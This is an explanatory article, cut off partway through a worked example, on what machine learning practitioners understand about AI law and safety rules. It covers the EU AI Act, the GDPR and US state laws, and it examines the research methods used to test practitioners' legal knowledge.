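# What machine learning practitioners understand about AI law and safety rules

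## The rules that bind AI developers, and who has to apply them

Machine learning practitioners are the engineers, data scientists, product managers and designers who build or run machine learning products. Most are not lawyers, but many of their everyday technical choices also settle legal questions, and these choices often take effect before anyone with legal training sees them.

Choosing training data is a typical case. An engineer who needs examples of customer complaints finds a suitable dataset on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The page gives no licence and doesn't say where the complaints came from. Under copyright law, the author keeps the rights unless a licence grants them, so a user has to rely on a legal exception, but the engineer may assume that anyone can use the data. If the complaints contain names or phone numbers, privacy law applies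 too. Missing licences are common. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites an earlier count in which only 27.6% of datasets and 37.8% of models on the platform declared a licence in machine-readable form, though some of the rest may state one in ordinary prose. An engineer who downloads the file and starts a training run has in effect decided for the whole company, possibly without noticing, that copyright and privacy law allow it.

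### Four kinds of rules

Copyright aside, four kinds of rules affect how developers build AI products. Three are law, and the fourth began as voluntary company policy and has recently become partly law.

Anti-discrimination law predates machine learning and applies to decisions whatever tool produces them. It forbids employers, lenders, landlords and others from disadvantaging people because of a protected attribute such as sex or ethnic origin. Engineers can be surprised by what it requires. For example, US federal employment law bars different cutoff scores for men and women on a hiring test, so an engineer whose screening model passes too few women cannot simply lower the pass mark for them. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces these rules in employment, and rejected applicants can sue. In Europe, national courts and equality bodies enforce anti-discrimination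 law. In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI legislation so that bodies supervising non-discrimination law can obtain AI documentation through product safety authorities, which means a test report written for one regulator may reach another.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the main European law on personal data. Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful basis, such as consent or legitimate interest, for each use of personal data. An engineer who wants to train a chatbot on old support conversations has to make sure the company has a lawful basis for that training, and the fact that it already stores the conversations is not enough. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

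Data protection law sometimes conflicts with anti-discrimination law. To check whether a model treats ethnic groups alike, a team usually needs to know people's ethnic origin, which is among the data the GDPR protects most strongly. The law firm Cooley reports that EU lawmakers rejected a looser rule in 2026, so a company may process such data to find and correct bias only where this is strictly necessary, and with safeguards.

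AI-specific laws are the newest legal rules that bind developers. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. For example, anyone who builds an image generator must make sure its output carries a mark that software can read, such as a watermark or metadata. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group. National authorities supervise most other systems. In the United States, states make most of the AI-specific rules, and state attorneys general do most of the enforcement.

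A safety framework is an AI company's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025 in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop a release. Eight included conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework at that time set one threshold at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company committed not to deploy a model above that threshold until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Engineers on the testing team therefore have to draw out the model's full abilities before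 launch and report results that may delay it.

At first only the company itself could enforce its framework. California changed this for the largest developers with Senate Bill 53, which requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties if they do not. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to implement, publish and follow theirs, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The company still chooses most of the content, including its thresholds. But if an employee at one of these companies skips a test promised in the framework, the company may now be breaking state law. At a smaller developer, skipping the test would usually break only an internal policy.

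### Provider and deployer

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a system or model and places it on the market, and a deployer uses a system in its work. A software firm that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with it is a deployer. A company that builds such a tool for its own hiring is both.

The EU AI Act covers providers that place systems or models on the EU market, wherever the providers are established, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cooley adds that the Act covers companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU.

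A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. High-risk systems are those that the Act subjects to strict duties because of their intended purpose or the product they are part of. For example, an employer can take on these duties within an afternoon if one of its engineers applies a general text classifier to job applications.

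A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, covers more conduct by providers than by deployers. According to Cooley, a deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose. A provider breaks it by marketing a system for that purpose, or by marketing one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images, even if nobody at the company intended it to. The provider's engineers therefore have to find out what their model does when someone misuses it.

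Colorado makes a similar distinction between developers and deployers. Under its new law, a developer can be liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. A product manager who adds "also suitable for tenant screening" to a web page may therefore widen the company's liability.

### Where AI-specific law stands in December 2026

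The AI Act applies in stages, and the EU has changed the dates of some of them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most high-risk duties six days before they were due to start. According to Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Anyone who learned the timetable from a course in 2025 now has several dates wrong. The EU dates below follow the amended Act.

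| Law | What applies | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans on certain AI practices | Since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a chatbot | Since 2 August 2026; generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
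| EU AI Act | Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Added bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | From 2 August 2028 |
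| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and transparency for large frontier developers | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, disclosures and incident reports | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties similar to New York's, plus annual independent audits | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices, explanations and correction rights when automated tools influence important decisions about people | From 1 January 2027 |

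The laws of California, New York and Illinois concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules under the act (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July. Its law takes effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026) and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

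Colorado's law will affect far more practitioners, because it covers ordinary businesses that use automated tools for lending, housing, hiring or health care. It replaces a broader 2024 statute that never took effect. The legislature dropped the older law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to every decision an automated tool influences, which an engineer who hears about the change could easily miss. Only the attorney general can enforce the new statute, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

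The details of Colorado's law were still unsettled in the autumn. The statute requires the attorney general to adopt clarifying rules before 1 January 2027, and according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, comments stayed open until at least 26 October. On that day Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would see final rules only shortly before they had to comply. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants a delay, but its point about timing is fair. The AI company xAI has also challenged Colorado's legislation in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the case could delay the law's start. On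 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, still gave the start date as 1 January, when California's separate rules on automated decisions also take effect.

Congress could still override much of this. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft in September that would override state AI laws. The draft doesn't change anyone's current duties, and a team that stops preparing because of it may be unready if the bill doesn't pass.

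### Why legal questions land with engineers

Regulators normally pursue the company and rarely fine individual engineers. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) still consider practitioners central to compliance because they handle the data and carry out the procedures. Their paper, *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, reports a survey of more than 180 data practitioners in the EU.

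One reason is that legal duties often turn on technical facts that nobody else in the company knows. The amount of computation behind a model is a good example. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In New York the line for a frontier model is 10²⁶, and the bill text from the New York State Senate includes the operations spent on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of text) and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

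6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That model is above the European threshold but below New York's. A lawyer can look up both thresholds in minutes, but only the training team knows the token count and whether anyone logged the fine-tuning runs.

Design choices can also determine whether a rule applies. California's rules on automated decisions apply when a tool replaces human judgment. Zweifel-Keegan explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If a designer gives the reviewer only a score and an "approve" button, it is hard to argue that the reviewer analysed anything, and the tool probably falls under the rules. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market before the new deadlines generally stays outside the high-risk duties until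 its design changes significantly. Replacing the model inside a hiring tool in 2028 might be such a change, though the people planning the upgrade may think of it as maintenance.

The other reason is that legal texts state principles rather than the criteria engineers need. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", a phrase Wang and colleagues use to show how far a legal duty can be from anything measurable. An engineer who writes a data check has to choose what error rate triggers an alarm and how often to refresh records, and the GDPR specifies neither. If the engineer picks 2% and six months, those figures become the company's working interpretation of the law, whether or not a lawyer sees them. Colorado's law raises the same difficulty with tools that "materially influence" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor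 and must affect the outcome, but whether a ranking that recruiters glance at qualifies depends on how they use it.

### Awareness, knowledge and application

Practitioners can understand a rule at three levels: awareness is having heard of it, knowledge is being able to say what it requires, and application is reaching the right result on a real case.

Some developers on Hugging Face know about the AI Act but misapply it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million repository cards there, including model cards, which document a model's training, uses and limits. Some cards state that the Act does not apply, in certain cases on the ground that the model has not been certified. But lack of certification exempts nobody, because a provider comes under the Act by placing a model on the EU market. If the model is a general-purpose one offered in Europe, the card's author is wrong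 to say the Act does not apply. If the model does only one narrow task, the duties for general-purpose models may indeed not apply, in which case the author was right by luck. Even a developer who can list every document the Act requires for a general-purpose model may misjudge whether a fine-tuned version of someone else's model counts as one.

The belief about certification is a mistake about a clear rule. An engineer who cannot say what error rate makes personal data "accurate" has not made a mistake, because the rule is unclear and a lawyer might hesitate too. A team may also know that a chatbot must identify itself as AI and still drop the notice to meet a launch date. From outside, all three can look like the same failure to comply. Training can correct the belief about certification, but it cannot settle what error rate counts as "accurate", and it is unlikely to stop the team from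 dropping the notice.

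## How researchers test what practitioners understand

Researchers have to find out what a team's members believed to tell whether the team misread a rule, found it unclear or ignored it. Asking them directly is easy, but people misjudge their own knowledge and may hide gaps in it. Researchers can also set tasks that an expert can mark, or examine what people wrote and built when nobody was testing them.

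### Five methods

The table shows five methods applied to the same AI Act rule, under which an employer that uses an ordinary text classifier to screen job applicants can take on a provider's duties.

| Method | What happens | Level it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Participants rate how well they know the AI Act on a scale from 1 to 5 | Awareness, mixed with confidence |
| Knowledge question | Participants mark a statement of the rule as true, false or unsure | Knowledge |
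| Classification of a real case | Participants read the documentation of an actual hiring tool and decide who has which duties | Application |
| Short invented scenario | Participants judge two stories that differ only in what the classifier sorts: support requests or job applications | Application, and whether people see which fact matters |
| Records in code and model repositories | Researchers read the model cards, code comments and change logs that teams left behind | Application in real work; knowledge only by inference |

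Interviewers can use any of the first four methods, but they mostly ask people to describe their work. The resulting self-reports are more detailed than a rating.

### What 161 studies show

Most of this research relies on interviews. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who build AI in companies. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new studies. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. As a result, researchers know much more about how Western practitioners describe their work than about how they would do on a test.

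The review's main finding is that awareness rose but knowledge lagged. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work until a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even people without a responsible AI role could usually explain why the subject mattered. Law appears to have raised awareness, since European practitioners were consistently more aware and often attributed this to the GDPR, and privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities.

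Most of the evidence for this rise compares different people at different times. More respondents were concerned about fairness in a 2024 survey than in a 2019 one, but the two surveys recruited participants differently. Interviewing the same people again is a stronger design. Deng and colleagues cite Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023 and found that they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. These interviews still show only what practitioners perceived, and some of them may just have learned what they were expected to say.

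Deng and colleagues cite more than 120 papers in which practitioners lacked the expertise or training for responsible AI work, even when it was their job. This figure counts papers, so it doesn't show what share of practitioners lack the knowledge. Some of the papers rely on participants' own reports that missing knowledge was their biggest obstacle. In others, researchers observed people making mistakes, which is better evidence. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts from an interpretability tool that they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. In interviews conducted between 2021 and 2025, people who wanted to use fairness software often could not tell its main metrics apart.

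These findings have limits when applied to law. Responsible AI includes much that no statute requires, so a developer may care about transparency without having heard of the AI Act's transparency duties. The review also covers papers only up to August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

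### What self-ratings miss

*From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 professionals, most of whom worked on projects that the AI Act affects. Fourteen rated the Act as at least "rather important". About two-fifths felt confident in their knowledge of it, and about a third rated theirs as low. Respondents did not have to state what the Act requires, so the survey cannot show whether the confident ones knew more than the others. Some judged that their projects were outside the Act's scope, and they could have reported feeling well prepared even if that judgment was wrong.

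A low readiness score can come from better understanding. Respondents who worked on high-risk systems reported more advanced internal discussions of the Act than other respondents did, yet their readiness scores averaged 40 out of 100, against 60 for the others. Perhaps they had looked closely enough to see how much remained to do, but this is a guess, since the group had only five people.

Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2024), in *GDPR*, compared self-ratings with answers to factual questions. They surveyed 102 UK workers who had been with the same employer since before the GDPR applied. Only 14 worked in IT, so the results are weak evidence about AI developers, but the design is instructive. Asked how well they knew what their company had to do to comply, participants gave themselves 48 out of 100 on average. They then saw seven statements about company duties and did much better on most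 of them than that rating suggests. For example, 94% recognised that companies must use data fairly, lawfully and transparently.

However, a participant could have got six of the seven statements right just by answering "yes" to every one, because six were true according to the researchers' answer key. The only false statement was that companies may keep data for longer than necessary, and 75% of participants rejected it.

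A second list, on consumers' rights, was a harder test because half its statements were false. The invented rights included a small payment for the use of one's data and a share of any fine a regulator imposes on a company. While 59% of participants got every real right correct, only 20% correctly rejected every invented one. The other 80% did not all believe in rights that do not exist, since many answered "unsure", which Buckley and colleagues consider a sensible response to a right one has never heard of. A list of only real rights would have hidden this weakness. In a company, a similar mistake could lead an engineer to drop a lawful feature because they believe in a prohibition that does not exist.

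Answer keys can also be doubtful. Buckley and colleagues marked as true the statement that companies must make data available to national security bodies if asked, and 49% of participants were unsure about it. Elsewhere they describe this as an exemption, but an exemption that permits disclosure does not require it. Some participants may have been unsure because they read the statement carefully.

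Repeating a question helps separate knowledge from guessing. Buckley and colleagues asked participants twice, eight weeks apart, to pick the UK's data protection regulator from a list. In the second round 47% chose correctly, but only 34% did so both times.

### Judging designs against a legal text

Some of the clearest tests of whether people can apply legal rules come from health software and are more than a decade old. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Legal Implementation Readiness Decisions*, Massey, Smith and colleagues describe a test they ran in spring 2011 with 32 computer science graduate students. The students were given 31 requirements (sentences stating what a program must do) for a medical records system. They had 45 minutes to decide whether each one met the technical safeguards in the regulations under HIPAA, the US law on health records. They had attended a lecture on compliance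 and received the legal text, a glossary and a table linking each requirement to the relevant paragraphs. Because of the table, they didn't have to find those paragraphs themselves, which is a hard part of real work.

The researchers compared the students' majority vote on each requirement with the consensus of three experts. The majority accepted 14 of the 16 compliant requirements (87.5%) but caught only 3 of the 15 non-compliant ones (20%). Overall, the vote was right on 17 of the 31 requirements, one more than if the students had approved them all.

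The students mostly erred by approving non-compliant requirements, which can put unlawful software into use. Rejecting a compliant requirement is less dangerous because it only leads to a second look. A statistical model based on simple features of the relevant legal text, such as the number of exceptions and cross-references, identified 12 of the 15 non-compliant requirements. The model had an advantage over the students because the researchers had fitted it to the experts' answers. Still, the result suggests that a team could use dense cross-references as a signal to call a lawyer.

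In *Evaluating Legal Implementation Readiness Decision-making*, Massey, Otto and Antón (2015) reported two more experiments with the same requirements. The percentages below show agreement with the experts.

| Experiment | Students | Average individual | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 56% | 55% by simple majority |
| Second | 34 | 56% | Not comparable |
| Third | 14 | 51% | 55% after discussion |

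In the third experiment, the students discussed each requirement and tried to reach a unanimous decision. They did not agree on seven of the 31 and treated those as non-compliant. Massey warned in the 2014 dissertation *Legal Requirements Metrics for Compliance Analysis* that such caution would probably lead teams to build more than the law demands. Individual ability also varied, and the best student in the second experiment agreed with the experts on 77% of the requirements.

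The experts' answers were less certain than these percentages suggest. All three experts co-wrote the 2011 paper, and only one had a law degree. Before they met to compare answers, all three agreed on only 19 of the 31 requirements. One disputed requirement was that the system log every new employee account. Two experts accepted it. The third argued that the regulation's broad wording also required logging failed attempts to create an account, and the other two were persuaded. Any student who accepted the requirement was marked wrong, even though two of the three experts had initially accepted it too.

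Researchers can look for unclear rules before they test anyone. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (2014), Massey, Rutledge and colleagues asked 17 technologists and policy analysts to mark every ambiguity in 104 lines of a US regulation on health records. The participants found about 33 each within 50 minutes, but did not agree strongly on the number or type of ambiguities. A test built on passages like these would partly measure how clearly the regulation was written.

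Professionals might do better than students, though the little evidence here is not encouraging. *An empirical investigation of software engineers' ability to classify legal cross-references* (Maxwell, Antón and Earp, 2013) studied a narrower skill, and according to Massey and colleagues, the professional engineers in that research could not classify the references accurately. A study at Siemens has since used classification with AI systems. Escher, Bilik and colleagues came closer to daily development work by studying how fifteen teams, nine of them made up only of computer scientists, translated law into code. An expert can compare the resulting program with the statute line by line.

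### Invented scenarios and repository records

A good scenario changes only one fact. In the 2011 experiment's training session, for example, the trainers presented a requirement that lets people change their user ID. It violates HIPAA's rule that each user must have a unique identifier, because two people could end up with the same ID. The trainers then added the words "so long as the user ID remains unique". The requirement still fails, because one user could adopt an ID that another had given up, and the access log would show two people under the same ID. A participant who spots only the first problem knows the rule but cannot yet apply it reliably.

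Scenarios are also easier than real work because the writer has already picked out the facts that matter. An engineer who answers a scenario correctly may not notice, during a busy week, that a colleague has connected the company's text classifier to the recruitment inbox.

Developers write repository records in the course of real work, not for a researcher. A false legal statement on a model card, like those that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found on Hugging Face, is therefore fairly direct evidence of a misunderstanding, unless the developer copied it from another card without thinking. Omissions are harder to interpret, because a card that never mentions the AI Act may come from a developer who has not heard of it or from one who correctly concluded that it does not apply. Public repositories also leave out the work that companies keep private.

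### How much a percentage can bear

In the survey by Lai and colleagues, 53% of respondents wanted AI tools for checking requirements to work only with mandatory human approval. That is 8 people out of 15. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved such a figure. A method suited to small samples, the Wilson interval, calculates it from the observed share p and the number of respondents n, with z = 1.96:

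(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 8 of 15, this gives:

(0.661 ± 0.283) / 1.256 = 0.30 to 0.75

The true share could plausibly be under a third or as high as three quarters, so the survey cannot show that most practitioners hold this view. In a survey of 185 people, roughly the size of the one by Wang and colleagues, the interval would run from 43% to 57% if half gave the same answer. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many participants.

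Tests with few questions also give imprecise results. The finding that students caught 20% of non-compliant requirements is based on 15 requirements. If these were a random sample of all such requirements, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 45%.

### Who takes part, and what they admit

The formula assumes a random sample, which surveys of practitioners almost never have. Lai and colleagues shared their link through social media, mailing lists and direct contacts, and acknowledge that their respondents came disproportionately from organisations already interested in the AI Act. A larger sample would not correct this bias. Suppose that half of all developers know a certain rule, and that they are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about it. About two thirds of the respondents will then know the rule, however many people the survey reaches.

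To reduce this bias, researchers can draw participants from a complete list, such as all the engineers at one company, or set quotas for different groups. Buckley and colleagues matched their sample to the UK population by gender, age and education. Deng and colleagues say that companies' reluctance to give researchers access remains a serious obstacle.

People who do take part may make their answers sound better than the truth, because they want to appear competent or because admitting that their team ignored a legal duty could harm their employer. Lai and colleagues kept their survey anonymous, worded it neutrally and offered "don't know" as an answer, but still could not rule out overly optimistic replies. Participants may also answer carelessly. After people rushed through an earlier round, Buckley and colleagues added nonsense items, such as a consumer right to swim across the Channel.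 In the final survey, seven of the 102 participants failed one of the seven checks and nobody failed more.

Researchers can use a coin toss to protect participants who answer sensitive questions. Each participant tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads and tells the truth on tails. If the question is "Have you ever trained a model on data without checking its licence?", a "yes" doesn't incriminate the participant, because the coin may have landed heads. Researchers can still estimate how many participants have done so. If 70% answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from heads, and the estimated share is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 40%. This estimate is less precise than one from the same number of truthful direct answers, because about half the answers depend only on the coin.

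### Checking a claim that "developers do not understand the law"

1. Did participants do something that an expert could mark, or did they only rate themselves?
2. Did the experts agree on the right answers before they discussed them? If not, the rule may be unclear.
3. What score would a participant get by guessing, or by answering "yes" every time?
4. Were the participants working AI developers, or were they students or general office staff?
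5. How many people and how many questions lie behind each percentage, and how did the researchers recruit those people?
6. Has the law changed since the test?
7. If the evidence is a broken rule, what shows that the developers misunderstood it and did not simply ignore it?

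## Deciding whether a law applies to a system

Before a team can follow a law, someone has to decide whether the law covers its system. This takes several decisions under the EU AI Act, which has a general scope and then divides the systems within that scope by risk. Smaller companies often struggle to tell which rules apply to a given use, according to *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper that draws on interviews. New York City's law on hiring algorithms is much narrower, but employers judge for themselves whether it covers them, and few have published the audit it requires.

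### The AI Act's classification, step by step

The European Commission explains the Act's risk classes as a pyramid, with a few banned practices at the top and a broad base of systems that pose little risk. Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that this classification is incomplete, because the rules for a system depend on the Act's general scope as well as on the risk level. A developer has to answer a series of questions. Those below follow the Act's 2024 text, much as Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) arranged it for a classification tool in *Self-Service or Not?*. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a team should check its answers against the current version.

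1. Does the Act reach the system? It does if a company places the system on the EU market or puts it into service there, or if people use its output in the EU. Military systems and systems built solely for scientific research are exempt.
2. Is it an AI system? The Act means a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A program that only follows rules written by a person falls outside.
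3. Does it involve a banned practice? Article 5 lists these practices, which include social scoring. Apart from a few narrow exceptions, nobody may sell or use a system for them.
4. Does product law make it high-risk? This route has two conditions. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of 20 EU laws that the Act lists in Annex I. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product.
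5. Does it serve a listed high-risk use? Annex III names uses such as hiring, education and credit. A system on the list can still escape the class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only sorts incoming documents by type. This exception is never open to a system that profiles people.
6. Do transparency duties apply? They cover systems that interact directly with people, generate text, images, audio or video, recognise emotions, or sort people into categories by biometric data.

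A system that matches none of steps 3 to 6 poses minimal risk, and the Act only encourages its provider to follow voluntary codes. Most of the steps involve comparing a system with a list, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the exception in step 5 requires someone to assess the concrete probability of significant harm to individuals, and that the Act leaves part of this assessment to providers and deployers.

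One system can fall into two classes, because the transparency duties also apply to high-risk systems. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk because it is used in hiring, and it must also tell applicants that they are talking to an AI. An engineer who stops after classifying the chatbot as high-risk would miss this disclosure duty, which already applies, while the high-risk duties for hiring start only in December 2027.

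### Practitioners classify their own systems

Schnitzer and colleagues turned these questions into a web tool and studied how people used it. All three authors work at Siemens. The participants worked at a company that the paper describes only as global, with more than 100,000 staff. Two legal experts checked the questions against the Act. Users could open definitions, examples of classified systems, links to the legal text and contact details for an expert.

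In the first round, 11 practitioners each classified a real system from their own work and shared their screens with at least two researchers. The systems included software that runs heating and ventilation in buildings and a tool that highlights legal clauses in documents. In the second round, 67 employees worked alone after a short tutorial. The researchers logged the employees' clicks and gave them a questionnaire at the end.

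The observed users often had trouble deciding whether they had an "AI system". In February 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, the Commission published guidelines that settle part of this by stating that machine learning counts. The guidelines also exclude certain systems with a "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, but they don't define how limited that capacity must be. A team whose product makes simple statistical forecasts may therefore still be unsure whether the product is an AI system.

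The term "safety component" caused trouble partly because the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define it differently. An engineer who has worked with machinery for years may apply the Machinery Regulation's definition and misclassify the system without noticing, so experience with product law could make this error more likely.

Participants also struggled to tell whether product law required an outside assessment. This requires knowing the scope and procedures of each product law that might apply, which Schnitzer and colleagues consider more than most practitioners can reasonably be expected to know. A team that wrongly concludes it needs no outside assessment may discover the high-risk duties only after it has settled the design, when changes can be expensive.

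When answering the question on banned practices, several participants considered how a system could be misused instead of what it was intended to do. For example, the developer of a room sensor might mark it as a banned practice because an employer could use it to monitor workers' moods. Participants who reasoned this way often misclassified the system, and a team that makes this mistake may drop a lawful product. The researchers attributed the mistake to the wording of Article 5, which describes actions and outcomes, whereas the high-risk rules describe systems. Developers of image generators do have to consider misuse, because the new ban on non-consensual sexual images can also cover images that nobody at the company intended.

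Participants answered more confidently when their system had a clear purpose. Those whose systems had many functions, or were still in development, often could not say exactly what they were classifying.

Ten of the 11 observed users answered a follow-up questionnaire, and half of those ten felt confident about classifying a system with the tool on their own. Only a quarter agreed that the wording of the questions had caused them difficulty, although the researchers had watched people misread it. The researchers had sometimes explained a question when asked, so participants may not have noticed the problem.

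Of the 67 unobserved users, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question about product law and outside assessment. Users mostly opened the definitions and examples, and the links to the legal text helped least. Only six of the 67 opened the expert's contact details, yet access to an expert received the highest helpfulness rating in the questionnaire. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that an expert is very useful to people who need one. Some users may also have needed one without knowing it, because they had misread a question and felt sure of their answer.

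The study measured only users' confidence, not whether they classified their systems correctly. The researchers saw several people misclassify their systems, but the paper gives no error rate, and the study had no comparison group without the tool. The other 46 unobserved users may have understood every question, or some may have applied the wrong definition of "safety component" without noticing any difficulty. The paper's claim that explanations and examples improve classification is therefore based only on users' clicks and opinions.

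### How often people choose the right class

An earlier, smaller experiment did measure accuracy. Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background. Participants sorted short descriptions of AI systems into four risk classes under the 2021 draft of the Act. They received the relevant articles in advance and had time to reread them. Each participant classified four systems with the articles alone, then four others with a 20-question decision tree.

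Four of the eight systems were "obvious" cases that the draft dealt with, such as a spam filter. The other four came from the literature on difficult cases. The researchers scored accuracy only on the obvious cases. They also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Values below 0.67 are too low for even tentative conclusions.

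| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, legal background | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 11 of 14 (78.6%) |
| Correct answers, other participants | 11 of 18 (61.1%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |
| Correct answers, everyone | 21 of 32 (65.6%) | 23 of 32 (71.9%) |
| Agreement on obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement on difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Hanif and colleagues published the percentages, and the counts follow from how they assigned cases to participants. The improvement was small, with one more correct answer in each group. Everyone also used the tree second, after some practice, and *Tough Decisions?*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, acknowledges that task order and learning could have influenced the results. The more robust finding is that people made many mistakes on easy cases. They still got 9 of 32 wrong with the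 articles and the tree in front of them.

Agreement on the difficult cases fell to almost nothing once people used the tree. Part of the reason may be its opening question, whether the system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values". Answering it takes a value judgement, and one participant with legal training wondered at what point harm becomes significant. Several participants with expertise in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited. Participants disagreed about a device that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going longer. Some considered it prohibited because it violates human dignity, while others thought it would benefit drivers and employers and called it high-risk.

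Even the answer key for the obvious cases is open to doubt. It classed a system that recognises patients' emotions as high-risk, but nearly half of the participants who used the tree on it chose limited risk. Hanif and colleagues count emotion recognition among the adopted Act's key changes to the list of high-risk uses, so limited risk may have been a defensible answer under the 2021 draft.

The tree saved time for people who did not know the Act but slowed down those who did. Neither group can expect certainty from it, because some of the difficulty comes from the law itself. Hanif and colleagues cite an estimate by the Initiative for Applied Artificial Intelligence that the risk class may be unclear for about 40% of companies' AI systems.

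### A worked case: detecting fights on trains

One of the 11 observed users classified software that analyses live camera footage in trains and looks for brawls, meaning movements that resemble physical violence. The paper does not give the class. If the provider trained the software on video clips and sells it to a rail operator in Germany, the first two steps are easy, because the system is on the EU market and uses machine learning. Two careful engineers could disagree at four later points.

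| Question | One engineer | The other engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a banned practice? | Yes, because police could add face recognition and identify passengers live | No, because the provider built it to find fights and it identifies nobody |
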